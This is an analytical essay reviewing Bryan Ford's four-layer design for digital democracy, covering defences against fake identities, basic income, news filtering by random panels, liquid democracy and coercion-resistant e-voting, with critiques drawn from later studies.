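# Bryan Ford's essay "Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology?" and its layered design for digital democracy

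## What the essay argues and how its four layers fit together

Bryan Ford's *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology?* is about whether people can design digital technology to support democracy instead of weakening it. Ford, a computer scientist, leads the Decentralized and Distributed Systems laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He proposes a design with four layers. The bottom layer is a way to tell real people from fake accounts. The next two are economic security and reliable information, and the top layer is deliberation and voting.

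The essay is the last chapter of *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*, a volume edited by Lucy Bernholz, Hélène Landemore and Rob Reich and published by the University of Chicago Press in early 2021. In Data & Society's recording of the launch event, also titled *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*, Reich says the editors spent six months choosing contributors and then held eighteen months of workshops, where philosophers, political scientists, historians and engineers met three times for several days. Ford wrote companion drafts during this process. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* first circulated in November 2018 in the discussions for the volume, according to its header, and its opening paragraphs are nearly the same as the essay's. Ford's list of his work on the subject, *Democracy*, dates a draft about money to June 2018 and the finished chapter to 1 February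 2021. A preprint was online by November 2020.

### The word "democratizing" and the two aims of the title

Ford begins by objecting to how technologists use the word "democratizing." They apply it to technology that becomes cheap and widely available. He argues that this usage assumes, without evidence, that having plenty of inexpensive gadgets makes a society more democratic. He offers three counterexamples. Social networks let almost everybody publish, but turned into advertising businesses that run on mass surveillance. Propagandists weaponized free expression online. Bitcoin, the digital currency that works without banks, attracted mainly money launderers and scammers.

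Ford considers a technology democratic only if people take part in it as equals, and Bitcoin best shows how a technology open to everyone can fall short of that. Anyone may use the currency, but a newcomer must either buy coins from someone who has them or win them by "mining", a contest of computing power. By the time Ford wrote, only a few large operators with cheap electricity and specialized hardware could mine at a profit, so influence still depended on wealth.

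These examples refute the idea that cheapness is enough, but despite their tone, they do not show that cheap technology does harm on balance. Ford himself points to evidence that the spread of mobile phones in poorer countries has helped to reduce inequality. His argument needs only the weaker claim that the result depends on the design, which the examples support.

The title combines two aims. Technologizing democracy means using technology for self-government, through e-voting, online deliberation or liquid democracy (in which people vote directly or delegate their vote to someone they trust, issue by issue). The second aim, democratizing technology, is to put technology under the control of the people who live with it. Ford pursues this aim piecemeal, by asking who selects what appears in a news feed, who receives newly issued money, and who is accountable for the filtering on a platform.

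Ford had held the premise behind this aim for some years. In a 2017 panel speech, *Technology Governs Us. Will it Govern Us Well?*, he said that the rules coded into technology matter as much in governing people's lives as formal law does. He stated the aim most directly at the start of a companion paper, *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), where he asks who governs the digital world and finds no acceptable candidate. Governments lack the expertise and answer to the wrong constituency, since borders define their electorates but not online communities. Technology companies answer to no electorate. The volunteers who moderate Wikipedia or Reddit may be able and well-meaning, but nobody chose them to represent the wider public, and early arrivals and loud voices often dominate among them.

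Ford must first work out who belongs to an online constituency and how it can make sure that each member has only one vote. Both aims depend on the answer, because holding a ballot online and letting users govern a platform each require a roll on which every voter appears once.

The political theorist Süß (2022), reviewing the whole volume, complained that its contributors neglect the power that comes from owning, designing and controlling technology. She does not single out Ford, and the complaint is only partly fair to him. He calls the concentration of filtering power in a few profit-seeking companies a threat to democracy in its own right. He responds with designs for better systems, but does not explain how users would take control from the current owners or why those owners would adopt his designs voluntarily.

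Artificial intelligence has a limited place in the essay. Ford describes how machine learning helps abusers create convincing false accounts, solve the puzzles websites use to block bots, and generate deep fakes, which are synthetic videos of people. He also discusses the opaque algorithms that choose what users of large platforms see. He does not discuss how societies should govern the development of AI, for instance which systems companies may build or release. He took up governments' use of AI elsewhere, in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (November 2020).

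### Dahl's criteria and the borrowed architecture

Ford measures democracy by criteria from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who asked who governs when nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge and access to officials remain unequal. Ford uses three of Dahl's criteria. Inclusion requires that the political community exclude none of its members. Enlightened understanding requires that citizens have good information and the time and motivation to digest it. Control of the agenda requires that citizens have a say in both which questions are decided and how.

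Ford interprets all three in practical terms. Taking away people's vote is the crudest way to exclude them, but a lack of money or free time can also keep them from taking part, so the essay considers both. Someone working three precarious part-time jobs has the right to vote but may reasonably regard an informed vote as a luxury, and has no evening free for a town-hall meeting.

Ford's design takes its layered form from computer networking. Engineers describe networks with the OSI reference model, which divides communication into layers. Each layer offers a service to those above it and relies only on simpler services below. A web browser can request a page the same way whether the data travels by cable or radio, because lower layers handle the transmission, and engineers can replace the radio without rewriting the browser. Ford applies this rule to democracy. Each layer in his design depends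 only on lower layers, but it may draw on any of them, not just the one directly below.

| Layer, from the top | What it does | What it needs from below | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation and choice | Lets people discuss questions and decide them together | A roll of real people, time to take part, sound information | Informed citizens have no way to turn their views into a common decision |
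| Information filtering and selection | Picks accurate and varied information out of the flood | Real people to rate and select, money to pay for reporting | Citizens decide on the basis of falsehoods or a partisan slice of the news |
| Inclusion and economic empowerment | Secures a minimum of income and free time for everyone | A roll of real people, so that each receives one share | People who struggle to get by leave politics to those who can afford it |
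| Personhood and digital citizenship | Tells real people from fake accounts, with or without identifying them | Nothing | Fake accounts draw income, steer the news and cast votes |

Two of Dahl's criteria correspond fairly well to these layers. The two lower layers address inclusion, and the information layer addresses enlightened understanding, given the free time that economic security provides. Control of the agenda has no layer of its own, but it comes up in the economic layer, because people need time for it, and in the information layer, where Ford would let a representative sample of the population set priorities among topics.

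The layering also lets Ford avoid committing to a particular way of distributing resources. He discusses a universal basic income, possibly in the form of a digital currency, but says it might or might not be the right mechanism. He does insist that any democratic way of sharing out resources depends on knowing who the people are. If he is right, a society could replace one income scheme with another without changing the voting system.

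### One attack through all four layers

The threat that connects the layers of the design is the Sybil attack, in which one person or group gains influence by running many fake identities. Computer scientists named it after a well-known psychiatric case of multiple personality. Blocking abusers, the usual defence against abuse, fails here because a blocked abuser returns under another name.

A hypothetical example shows how a failure in the bottom layer damages the layers above it. Suppose an online community has 50,000 real members, and one operator adds 10,000 fake accounts. If the bottom layer doesn't catch them, the roll lists 60,000 people. If the community pays every account the same basic income, the operator collects a sixth of the money, which he can spend on more accounts. If the community draws 100 names at random from the roll to choose its news topics, he can expect about 17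 of the seats. If the real members reject a proposal by 27,000 to 23,000 but the fake accounts all vote for it, it passes by 33,000 to 27,000.

If *n* real people and *s* fake accounts vote, the side with the fakes wins once its share of the real vote exceeds 1/2 − *s*/(2*n*), which is 40 percent here. The operator may not need all of this advantage, since his seats on the news panel give him a chance to change real members' minds before they vote. Fixing the higher layers does not help much, because even flawless voting software would count all 33,000 votes, including the fake ones, and announce the wrong winner.

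This is the best argument for making personhood the bottom layer, but it applies only to systems that count people's votes or ratings. A newspaper whose editors choose the stories filters information without a list of its readers, and fake accounts cannot outvote the editors. Ford says that almost all realistic filtering mechanisms are open to Sybil attacks, which is true of those that rely on users' ratings and votes. He would presumably answer that only those mechanisms have a claim to be democratic.

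### Whether the layers depend only on what lies below

Ford's rule lets a layer depend only on those below it, but his own account of the base layer makes it depend partly on the layer above. For the base layer he favours pseudonym parties, in-person events held at the same time in different places, where each attendee receives one anonymous digital token. In the personhood paper, Ford concedes that people who have to work at the appointed hour will miss out. He suggests that employers might compensate them, or that businesses and governments might keep people free around the most important dates. But then the woman with three part-time jobs needs some economic security before she can collect the token that would entitle her to it.

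A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to set the rules, including how often the events take place, which groups may run them and what happens to a group whose count looks wrong. Ford considers splitting the globe into three large federations, each spanning about eight time zones, and accepts that a few determined people near the boundaries would manage to collect two tokens. How much of this inequality to tolerate is a political choice, as is the size of a basic income. If the organizers make these choices, an unelected body controls the electoral roll. If the token holders vote on them, the bottom layer, which determines who can vote, depends on the voting in the top layer.

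This conclusion follows from combining Ford's rule with his description of the events, though he does not draw it himself. Douglas Schuler comes close to it in *Counterpoint*, a Communications of the ACM column opposing another computer scientist's plan for e-democracy. He observes that designing participatory systems itself calls for participation, and that moving to such systems is a political process that no list of technical requirements can replace.

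This circularity doesn't necessarily make the design unworkable. Parliaments also pass the laws under which voters elect the next parliament. Because Ford's tokens expire, the holders from one round could vote on the rules for the next, with a founding group choosing the first set. Ford also provides checks that need no vote. Attendees who see a false count can refuse to sign it and go to a different event next time, and witnesses who normally attend elsewhere secretly visit organizers' events. But these checks test only whether the organizers counted honestly, not whether the rules were fair. And if token holders vote on their own electoral roll, the winners can bend the rules for the next contest, which is a long-standing problem in legislatures.

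The rule therefore describes reasonably well what a vote or a payment needs at the moment it happens, but it doesn't establish who governs the layers. That would take something like a constitution, and the stack has no place for one. Ford calls the design a "likely incomplete and imperfect sketch" and one of many possible arrangements, so the circularity leaves the sketch incomplete but doesn't refute it. The gap is still awkward because the second half of his title leads readers to expect a way of deciding who controls the technology.

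### The objection from democratic culture

Schuler's column in Communications of the ACM also makes a broader objection, that participation falls because democratic culture decays, not because technology is lacking. He argues that people who find government unresponsive become cynical and withdraw, and that moving voting online does not address their reasons. He lists weak civic education, the influence of money, gerrymandering and voter suppression among the problems that technology alone cannot fix. Schuler was answering Ehud Shapiro, who had written that e-democracy may be the only feasible remedy for democracy's decline, but much of what he says also applies to Ford.

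Jackie Ku, a political scientist, supports the objection with theory in *Client to Citizen*. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Ku holds that democratic habits come before democratic institutions, and that internet users have instead acquired the habits of clients who expect administrators to serve them. Ku cites Ford as an ally who wants a stronger civic culture online. This is a generous reading of Ford, who writes that people need education and "political culture" to have a basic sense of what democracy is, but devotes only one sentence to the point and none of his four layers.

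Ford does have some answers. He rejects technological optimism in his opening pages as firmly as Schuler does. His economic layer addresses lack of time, a cause of withdrawal unrelated to attitudes. He also thinks deliberation leaves participants feeling heard and with a better understanding of the issues, so institutions might build the culture they need. But he acknowledges that small panels drawn by lot give those benefits only to the few people selected, which is one reason he wants forms of participation open to everyone.

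Ford and his critics disagree about which has to come first, the habit of turning up in person or the institution. Ford's own evidence favours his critics, because all his examples of people turning up come from places where the habit already exists. He cites regular religious worship and the open-air assemblies of two Swiss cantons, Glarus and Appenzell Innerrhoden, where citizens have gathered to vote for hundreds of years.

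## Deliberation and voting: the top layer

Ford hopes institutions can build the habit of participation, which requires giving large numbers of people ways to participate. The top layer of his design offers panels chosen by lot, liquid democracy and internet voting. He considers all three promising but sees serious unsolved problems in each.

### Sortition

Sortition selects a small panel at random from the whole community to study a question properly on behalf of everyone else. The members hear experts, debate the question and report their conclusions. Since a panel costs little, Ford expects that governments could run many at once on different topics. Some blockchain systems scale the same way, by assigning tasks to many small, randomly chosen groups of computers.

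A random panel resembles the population only roughly. In a panel of 100, a group that makes up half the population will usually hold between 40 and 60 seats. A group that makes up one percent has a 37 percent chance of holding none (0.99 to the power of 100). Running more panels does not fully solve this. If each panel covers a different topic, the small group can still expect to have no seat on more than a third of them.

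Ford is more concerned about the people who are never selected, since they miss the benefits of taking part. Running panels in parallel lets a society deliberate on more questions, but few people would gain the experience of serving. Suppose a country of 10 million adults ran 100 panels a year with 200 members each. Each adult would have a 1 in 500 chance of serving in a given year, and after fifty years about 90 percent would never have served.

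*Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a research programme that grew out of a workshop in Leiden, raises the sharper objection that a lottery is itself a barrier to participation, so its legitimacy for settling political decisions is open to doubt. The programme's main example is the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which tried to combine panels with open participation. It reached more than 650,000 people online, and over 52,000 of them joined debates on the Decidim platform. Their contributions informed four panels of 200 randomly selected volunteers, though the panels and a plenary assembly did most of the deliberating, while most other participants could only write and endorse comments. The conference produced 49 proposals, but no clear legislative response followed.

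Taiwan's government got further with a narrower question, how to regulate the ride company Uber. More than 4,000 people deliberated for four weeks on the online platform Polis, and legislators adopted the results. Online platforms can evidently involve more people than a panel can, but people choose whether to join an open platform, so the process loses the representativeness that is sortition's main merit. The participation figures also don't show whether people left with the understanding and the sense of being heard that Ford values.

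### Liquid democracy and the delegate with too many votes

In liquid democracy everyone belongs to the deciding body, and each person chooses how much of the work to do. Delegations pass along a chain, so if Anna delegates to Ben and Ben to Clara, Clara casts three votes. Anna can take her vote back at any time. LiquidFeedback, the best-known software for this, automatically suspends a member's delegation whenever the member acts directly, according to *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026).

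The German Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010 and had more than 10,000 active users at the peak. One member, a professor, gathered so many delegations that Der Spiegel likened his vote to a decree, although he held no party office. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes the case and an earlier analysis of the party's data from 2010 to 2013. Members disputed the power of such "super-voters" so fiercely that many stopped using the system. Yet the super-voters often sided with the majority and did not use their full power to change results.

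Ford blames the software, LiquidFeedback, which let each member name only one delegate, who received the whole vote. Suppose 100 voters trust A, B and C almost equally, but each puts A slightly ahead. With a single choice, A receives all 100 votes despite the small difference in trust. If each voter splits the vote equally, each delegate holds about 33 votes, and A needs the support of B or C to win a vote. Ford therefore suspects that many of the risks are "easily fixed", though he admits that the drawbacks of a fix are unclear.

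Gölz and colleagues tested a similar remedy, in which a voter names two acceptable delegates and a central algorithm picks one of them to keep the largest number of votes held by any delegate as small as possible. They modelled a community that members join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability *d* to a randomly chosen earlier member, and otherwise votes directly. Let *S* be the number of votes that the first member holds once *t* people have joined. The next newcomer adds a vote to *S* with probability *d* × *S*/*t*, so on average *S* grows by a factor of (1 + *d*/*t*) at each step, or roughly as *t* to the power *d*. In a community of 5,000 where half of the newcomers delegate, the first member can expect about 80 votes, compared with an average of two for everyone who votes directly. Votes concentrate this way because many delegation chains lead back to the earliest members,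 even though nobody in the model favours popular delegates.

When every delegator names two people and the algorithm chooses between them, the largest vote total in a group of *t* members grows only as log₂(log *t*) plus a constant. For 5,000 members, the first term is about 3. In simulations, Gölz and colleagues found that most of the gain comes from the second name and that further names add little. They also found that splitting votes between the two delegates, instead of picking one, hardly changed the largest total. They prefer picking one because a voter can then hold a single representative to account.

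Their model also shows a weakness in the equal split from the A, B and C example. A newcomer who gives half a vote to each of two random members adds, on average, as much to the first member's total as a newcomer who gives a whole vote to one random member. The growth factor is therefore the same, and the first member can still expect about 80 votes. Equal splitting fixes the near-tie but doesn't stop votes from accumulating along chains of delegation. An algorithm could prevent this by directing votes away from powerful delegates, but voters would have to trust whoever runs it. Gölz and colleagues suggest assigning the delegates before anyone votes, so that the algorithm cannot favour an outcome, and letting dissatisfied voters take their votes back.

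Even the algorithm fails if voters favor popular delegates strongly enough. In one simulation with a strong popularity effect, 99 percent of delegators named the same person twice, and having two choices no longer helped. Gölz and colleagues could not check how strong the effect was in the Pirate Party because its privacy officer was unable to release the data.

Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, studied this flocking with real ballots but simulated delegations. They took 222 voters from a participatory budgeting vote in the Swiss town of Aarau and had the less expert half delegate to the others. When the simulated voters could not see one another's choices, the most popular delegate received 14 percent of first-choice delegations. When they could see them and followed the crowd strongly, that share rose to 64 percent. Nobody has measured how strongly real delegators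 follow the crowd, and the 64 percent figure assumes the strongest crowd-following that the researchers consider plausible. Still, each voter had one first choice in both cases, and only the visibility changed. This counts against Ford's diagnosis, because it means that a public display of popularity can produce a dominant delegate where single-choice delegation alone did not.

Li and Pournaras hide delegations until the count and let voters name backup delegates and submit their own ballot in case every delegate fails to vote. In their simulations, when the most popular 30 percent of delegates failed to vote, a system with one delegate per voter lost 30.2 percent of all ballots. Backup delegates reduced the loss to 20.8 percent, and adding the voter's own ballot reduced it to 2.7 percent. Li and Pournaras did not test vote splitting.

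Recent evidence from working systems comes mostly from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups whose members govern shared funds or software through votes on a blockchain. Li and Pournaras cite studies finding that a small subset of DAO delegates controls the vast majority of voting power, and that delegates vote on only about a third of proposals on average. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) summarizes earlier research indicating that delegation without limits can increase centralization even as it raises turnout. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns of "over-delegation" to one or a few people. These findings apply to democracies only in part, since DAO votes typically come with tokens, and rich members start with more of them. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), however, presents a theoretical model, which its authors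 consider more realistic, where extreme concentration does not arise. Concentration looks like the usual result in practice, but its harm is less certain.

In his companion paper on liquid democracy, Ford suggests giving voters more influence when they split their votes among several delegates. Under his quadratic rule, a delegate who receives a share *s* of someone's vote gains √*s* in voting power. A voter who splits equally between two people gives each 0.71 of a vote, or 1.41 in all, and one who splits among four gives 2 in all. A celebrity whose followers delegate to no one else would then need twice as many of them to match the combined power of four delegates who share their supporters equally. The serious drawback is that someone who trusts only one person has half the influence of someone who names four, and a disciplined party could double its power by telling supporters to split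 their votes among four loyal delegates.

### Servers and algorithms as delegates

Almost all the platforms Ford surveyed relied on one central server, and anyone who broke into it could alter results without detection. The server's legitimate operator may also be a danger. A father and son designed and ran the platform used by Italy's Five Star Movement, and many observers suspected that they had more control than the members. Ford notes growing interest in blockchain platforms that have no single operator, but judges them immature and open to the same fraud and privacy problems as other online voting.

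Voters may also delegate to a program, and in a loose sense many already do. Voting advice applications are websites that ask people for their opinions and name the candidates who match those opinions best. Ford cites a 2012 survey in which 20 to 40 percent of the electorate in several European countries had used one. Such tools can be opaque, and small design choices can tilt their advice. Because no free society can stop people from taking such advice, Ford would make it transparent. He compares it with vices that are safer to regulate than to ban. Advice programs would run inside the voting system as plug-ins. Their developers would have to publish the code, and the system would report how many voters followed each program.

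This proposal dates from 2018, and language models have since made publishing the code less useful. Inspecting a short program can reveal a bias, but a large model's code explains little about why the model favours a candidate. The usage figures remain useful. Li and Pournaras point out that if many voters delegate to the same model, a single failure or bias affects all their votes at once, and Ford's figures would at least show how many votes depended on that model.

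### Buying and coercing votes online

Delegation makes the secret ballot harder to protect. Followers need to see how their delegate votes, but if anyone can become a delegate, a vote buyer can require people to register as one and vote in public. Ford would separate the roles of delegate and voter, so that someone who takes public positions as a delegate can secretly withhold support from them as a voter. A vote buyer could then pay for a public endorsement without securing the person's vote, provided the system also hides or blurs small totals of support. This design requires a ballot that stays secret when people vote from home.

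Any vote cast outside a polling booth carries some risk of coercion or purchase, as a mail-in ballot fraud in North Carolina showed. E-voting particularly worries Ford because attacks on it scale. Tampering with paper ballots requires handling them, but an attacker anywhere in the world might break into the counting server or exploit one flaw shared by many phones. Vote buying scales too, since a "dark DAO" could use cryptocurrency to pay voters anonymously and across borders.

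Cryptography can let voters check that their ballots were counted, but a simple version of this check gives each voter a receipt that they could also show to a vote buyer. Estonia lets people override a coerced vote by voting again online. This does not help someone whose abuser watches them until the polls close or keeps the identity card they need to vote.

The cryptographers Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed fake credentials instead. A voter gets one real voting credential and any number of fakes, gives a fake to the coercer and votes privately with the real one. The system accepts votes cast with fakes but silently leaves them out of the count. This shifts the problem to registration, where the voter has to know which credential is real without being able to prove it to anyone else, and a corrupt registrar must not be able to hand out only fakes and keep the real ones.

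In *TRIP*, Merino, Colombo, Ford and colleagues (2025) offer a paper-based solution. The voter registers in person and enters a privacy booth containing a kiosk, a pen and a pile of envelopes, each bearing its own random code. To make a real credential, the voter scans a check-in ticket, and the kiosk prints a symbol and a first code, called the commitment. Only then does the voter choose an envelope with the matching symbol and scan it. The kiosk prints the rest of the receipt, and the voter puts the receipt in the envelope. To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole receipt at once. The finished credentials look alike, so the voter marks the real one in some private way.

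The order matters because the receipt records a mathematical proof that the credential is real, and the envelope supplies a challenge that the kiosk must not know in advance. In a textbook proof of the same kind, a prover wants to show that they know a secret number *x* behind a public value *h* = *gˣ*. They pick a random *w* and commit to *a* = *gʷ*. The checker replies with a random challenge *e*, the prover answers *r* = *w* + *ex*, and the checker confirms that *gʳ* = *a* × *hᵉ*. A prover who doesn't know *x* cannot answer an unforeseen challenge, but if they know *e* beforehand, they can pick any *r* and calculate a commitment that satisfies the equation, *a* = *gʳ*/*hᵉ*. The finished numbers do not show whether the commitment or the challenge came first, and in TRIP only the voter in the booth saw the order.

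All credentials from one visit carry the same encrypted tag, which contains the real credential's key. After the election, several servers shuffle the ballots to hide who cast them, compare each ballot's disguised key with the tags, and count only the ballots whose keys match. Anyone can check the shuffling and the count.

Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tried the procedure on 150 people recruited in a suburban park in Boston. A control group of 30 used only real credentials, and the other 120 learned about fake ones. Overall, 83 percent created their credentials and voted with them correctly and without help. The threat also appears to be real, since 39 participants (26 percent) said that they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote buying. They most often named family members as the source, who are well placed to defeat Estonia's approach.

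Most worryingly, nine of the 92 participants who made fake credentials failed to vote with their real one. In a real election, their votes would not be counted, and the system could not warn them without also alerting a coercer. About half of the participants who learned about fake credentials said they would create them in real life. If half of all voters did so and a tenth of them made this mistake, the count would omit about 5 percent of votes, which is more than the margin in many elections. Voters may make fewer mistakes if they load the real credential onto their own phone once, but anyone who loaded the wrong one would lose every vote until they registered again.

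The researchers also rigged the kiosk for 60 participants, so that it asked for the envelope first while supposedly making a real credential. Among those who had watched a video warning of hacked kiosks, 47 percent reported the problem, compared with 10 percent of the others. From the lower rate, Merino and colleagues calculate that a rigged kiosk has less than a 1 percent chance of cheating 50 voters without a report. But that rate comes from only three people out of 30. If the true rate were 3 percent, that chance would be about 22 percent, though cheating 200 voters would still very likely lead to a report. Large-scale theft would therefore probably be detected, provided that officials took the reports seriously.

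Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In the 2025 tests, the machines took at most 19.7 seconds to issue and activate one real and one fake credential, excluding the time people took. Counting a million ballots took about 14 hours on a large server, compared with 27 hours for Swiss Post's system. Civitas, an older design that also uses fake credentials, would have taken an estimated 1,768 years.

TRIP still requires trust. Voters under coercion must trust that the registrar is not working with their coercer, and ballots stay secret only if at least one of the counting servers is honest. Nobody can be allowed to record what happens in the booth, yet only 59 percent of the study's participants were willing to lock their devices away first. Voters also need a phone that casts the vote they intended, so a flaw common to many phones is still a danger, and other tools have to catch it. The system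 also assumes an accurate list of eligible voters.

Switzerland, where citizens vote about four times a year and mostly by post, has accepted weaker protection against coercion. As of October 2025, the government-approved Swiss Post system let voters verify their ballots and divided the central work among four independently run components, but it did not resist coercion, as Merino and colleagues note in their comparison. Online voting adds little new risk within the family, because a relative can already supervise a postal ballot. The greater new risk is that someone could buy votes from abroad and at scale.

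Ford and his co-authors also want to bring coercion-resistant voting to online communities and DAOs, which often cannot tell whether their voters are real people acting in their own interests. They suggest combining TRIP with pseudonym parties, so that attendance would replace the government's list of voters, but leave this to future work. Organizers would have to provide booths, kiosks and staff whom coerced members could trust at each event.

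## Information and economic security: the two middle layers

Even a vote that nobody can buy or coerce records only what voters believe when they cast it. Ford's two middle layers concern the news that reaches voters and the time and money they have to follow it.

### From Usenet to the platforms

Usenet, an early worldwide network of discussion groups, let anyone post on almost any subject, and no company owned it. Ford thinks its reliability led to its decline, because it delivered every message, good or bad, and hardly anyone could suppress one. Spammers took advantage, and most users moved to platforms such as Facebook and Twitter (now X), whose owners could remove abuse. These platforms protected people from some of the spam and trolling, at least until the abusers adapted. But the move also gave a few companies the power to choose what everyone sees, using algorithms that outsiders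 cannot examine and without being accountable to the public for them.

Researchers meanwhile kept looking for filters that need no owner. One proposal required an email's sender to solve a computing puzzle, which would take little computation for one message but too much for a million. Bitcoin mining later used the same idea. Another proposal was to filter by trust. Users of the encryption program PGP vouched for one another, and software could use such a network to show readers only content recommended by people they trust, either directly or through one other person.

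Ford doubts that this can work. Even technically skilled people rarely built trust networks, and a link on a popular platform is often no sign of trust, since many users follow strangers in the hope of being followed back. He also questions whether voters should rely on their friends for their view of the world, because this may create echo chambers and feed polarization, though he concedes that nobody has conclusively proved the effect.

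Later experiments give little support to Ford's view of echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 users around the 2020 US election. They found no measurable change in polarization or in any of the other attitudes they had chosen in advance.

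The ranking of posts seems to matter more. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. This changed how warmly participants felt about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues found that switching users from a chronological feed to X's algorithm moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction over seven weeks, and that switching the algorithm off did not move those opinions back.

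These trials changed some people's feeds for weeks or months, so they cannot rule out slower effects on a whole society. Within those limits, they weaken Ford's case against filtering by friends and strengthen his case against filtering by unaccountable companies.

### A news feed chosen by lot

Ford first proposes letting a random sample of citizens, chosen by sortition, select the topics and viewpoints in a news feed. Random selection gives the panel a fair mix of outlooks, but a small panel is bad at finding important stories that few people know about. Ford would therefore let its members delegate their votes, whole or in fractions, to outsiders they consider trustworthy and well informed on a topic.

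Suppose a panel has 100 members with one vote each. Every member keeps 0.4 of a vote and gives 0.2 to each of three outsiders. The members now hold 40 votes and the 300 outsiders hold 60, so the total is still 100, but 400 people are looking for stories. If each outsider then splits half of their share between two more people, another 600 join the search. The members still hold 40 votes, the first outsiders hold 30 and the newcomers hold 30. In his paper on liquid democracy, Ford compares voting power to a liquid, which people can divide as finely as they like without changing its volume.

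A larger panel alone would not help much. If one person in 10,000 knows that a certain dam is unsafe, a panel of 100 random people has a 1 percent chance of including someone who knows, and a panel of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance. The improvement has to come from members knowing whom to ask. If each of the 100 members has 150 acquaintances, with little overlap, the panel can reach about 15,000 people, one or two of whom would probably know about the dam.

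Delegation relies on the members' social circles, which Ford wanted voters to rely on less. The random draw at least ensures that these circles differ, but the people who end up holding the votes may not resemble the population, because members will tend to pick educated, well-connected people and may pick the same few. Ford says that delegation preserves the panel's representativeness, but this is true only of the members who delegate their votes.

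Community Notes on X is a large working system with a similar purpose, but volunteers run it, writing short corrections to posts and rating one another's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard, Judd and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the system's original name. The software uses past ratings to estimate a viewpoint for each rater and each note. It then predicts every rating as the sum of an average, the rater's general leniency, the note's general helpfulness and the match between the two viewpoints. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness is high after accounting for the match in viewpoints. A note with forty approving ratings spread across both political camps can therefore score higher than one with ninety from a single camp.

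This corrects for the political leanings of the volunteers who turn up, but not for the absence of people who never volunteer, such as Ford's worker with three part-time jobs. A random sample would include such people if they could afford to serve. Because notes need agreement across camps, a correct note may also stay hidden if one camp rejects it, whereas a panel could publish it by majority vote. However, volunteers can respond to far more posts than a small panel could. Community Notes volunteers comment on what is already circulating, while Ford's panel would also decide which subjects deserve attention.

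### Finding experts by repeated halving

Panel members will often need experts, and Ford doubts that ordinary citizens or politicians can tell real experts from "smooth-talking charlatans". Leaving the choice to professional bodies is also risky because existing experts choose their successors, who may share their blind spots. Experts can also be biased about their own field. Ford's example is technology developers, who see the benefits of their systems much more readily than the risks.

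Language models have since made the charlatan's job easier. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models. Changing their instructions made the models up to 27 percent more persuasive, mainly by getting them to give more information. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a lot of detail is a poor sign of expertise.

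Ford's second proposal relies on an easier judgment. People who cannot pick out the best expert in a field may still recognize someone who knows more than they do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each member of a community or panel names a few trustworthy people, inside or outside the group, who know more about the topic than the member does.
2. The organizers rank the people named by the votes they received.
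3. They drop the bottom half.
4. Those who remain name people in turn, and the process repeats.

Each round halves the number of candidates, from 64 to 32, then 16, then 8. Ford hopes that each round will draw on better-informed judges, so that charlatans who fool the public will eventually meet people they cannot fool. He calls this a hypothesis "yet to be fully developed and tested" and refers to his 2020 paper, *Experts and Charlatans, Breakthroughs and Bandwagons*.

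The procedure works if judges improve quickly enough. Suppose 8 of the 64 candidates are charlatans. If half of them survive the first cut, a quarter of those survive the second, and a tenth of those survive the third, the final eight will usually contain none. But if the whole field shares an error that the charlatans endorse, later judges may be no better at spotting them. If 90 percent of the charlatans survive each round, repeated voting amplifies the error, and they will make up about six of the final eight.

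Collusion is a danger even when everyone else votes sensibly. If each of the 64 participants names three people, and 12 of them secretly agree to name only one another, each colluder receives three nominations. If the 52 honest participants agree on ten outstanding experts, those ten receive all 156 honest nominations and the other 42 honest candidates get none. The first cut keeps the ten experts, all 12 colluders and ten others chosen by lot. The colluders' share of the group doubles from 19 to 38 percent, and they help judge the next round. They benefit from the agreement among honest voters because it leaves most of their rivals with no nominations.

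*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) simulates such manipulation in a system for rating scientists. When the system averaged an account's scores, farms of fake accounts could raise its rank. When it used the lowest score instead, attacks generally backfired, but the system ranked honest accounts less accurately.

An obscure specialist may be the best person on a question, but only a few colleagues may know it, and the procedure may eliminate the specialist before those colleagues have much influence. The first cut removes the most candidates and relies on the least informed judges. Removing fewer candidates in that cut would help but require more rounds, and better-informed nominators would also help. *PeerNomination* (2020) tested a related method in which people review some of their peers and nominate the best. In simulations, its accuracy improved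 quickly as each person reviewed more peers, and at nine reviews each it came close to a standard ranking rule that assumes nobody cheats. Ford's participants would name people they know without having to compare anyone's work, so this result suggests that his procedure may need better-informed nominators more than it shows that the procedure works.

### Why Ford rejects Bitcoin and local basic incomes

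None of this helps people who have no time to follow the news. Ford cites evidence linking political participation to economic inequality and concludes that voters' economic well-being may be as essential to democracy as the vote.

In Ford's view, Bitcoin cannot provide this security because its mining rewards go to those who can invest the most. Other cryptocurrencies replace computing power with storage space or with coins that owners lock up as a stake, but they still give more to those who already have more. *SoK* (2023), a survey of defences against fake identities, calls this a "one-dollar-one-vote" arrangement and says it encourages hoarding. The supply of new bitcoins also shrinks over time, with the total limited to about 21 million, so latecomers have less to mine.

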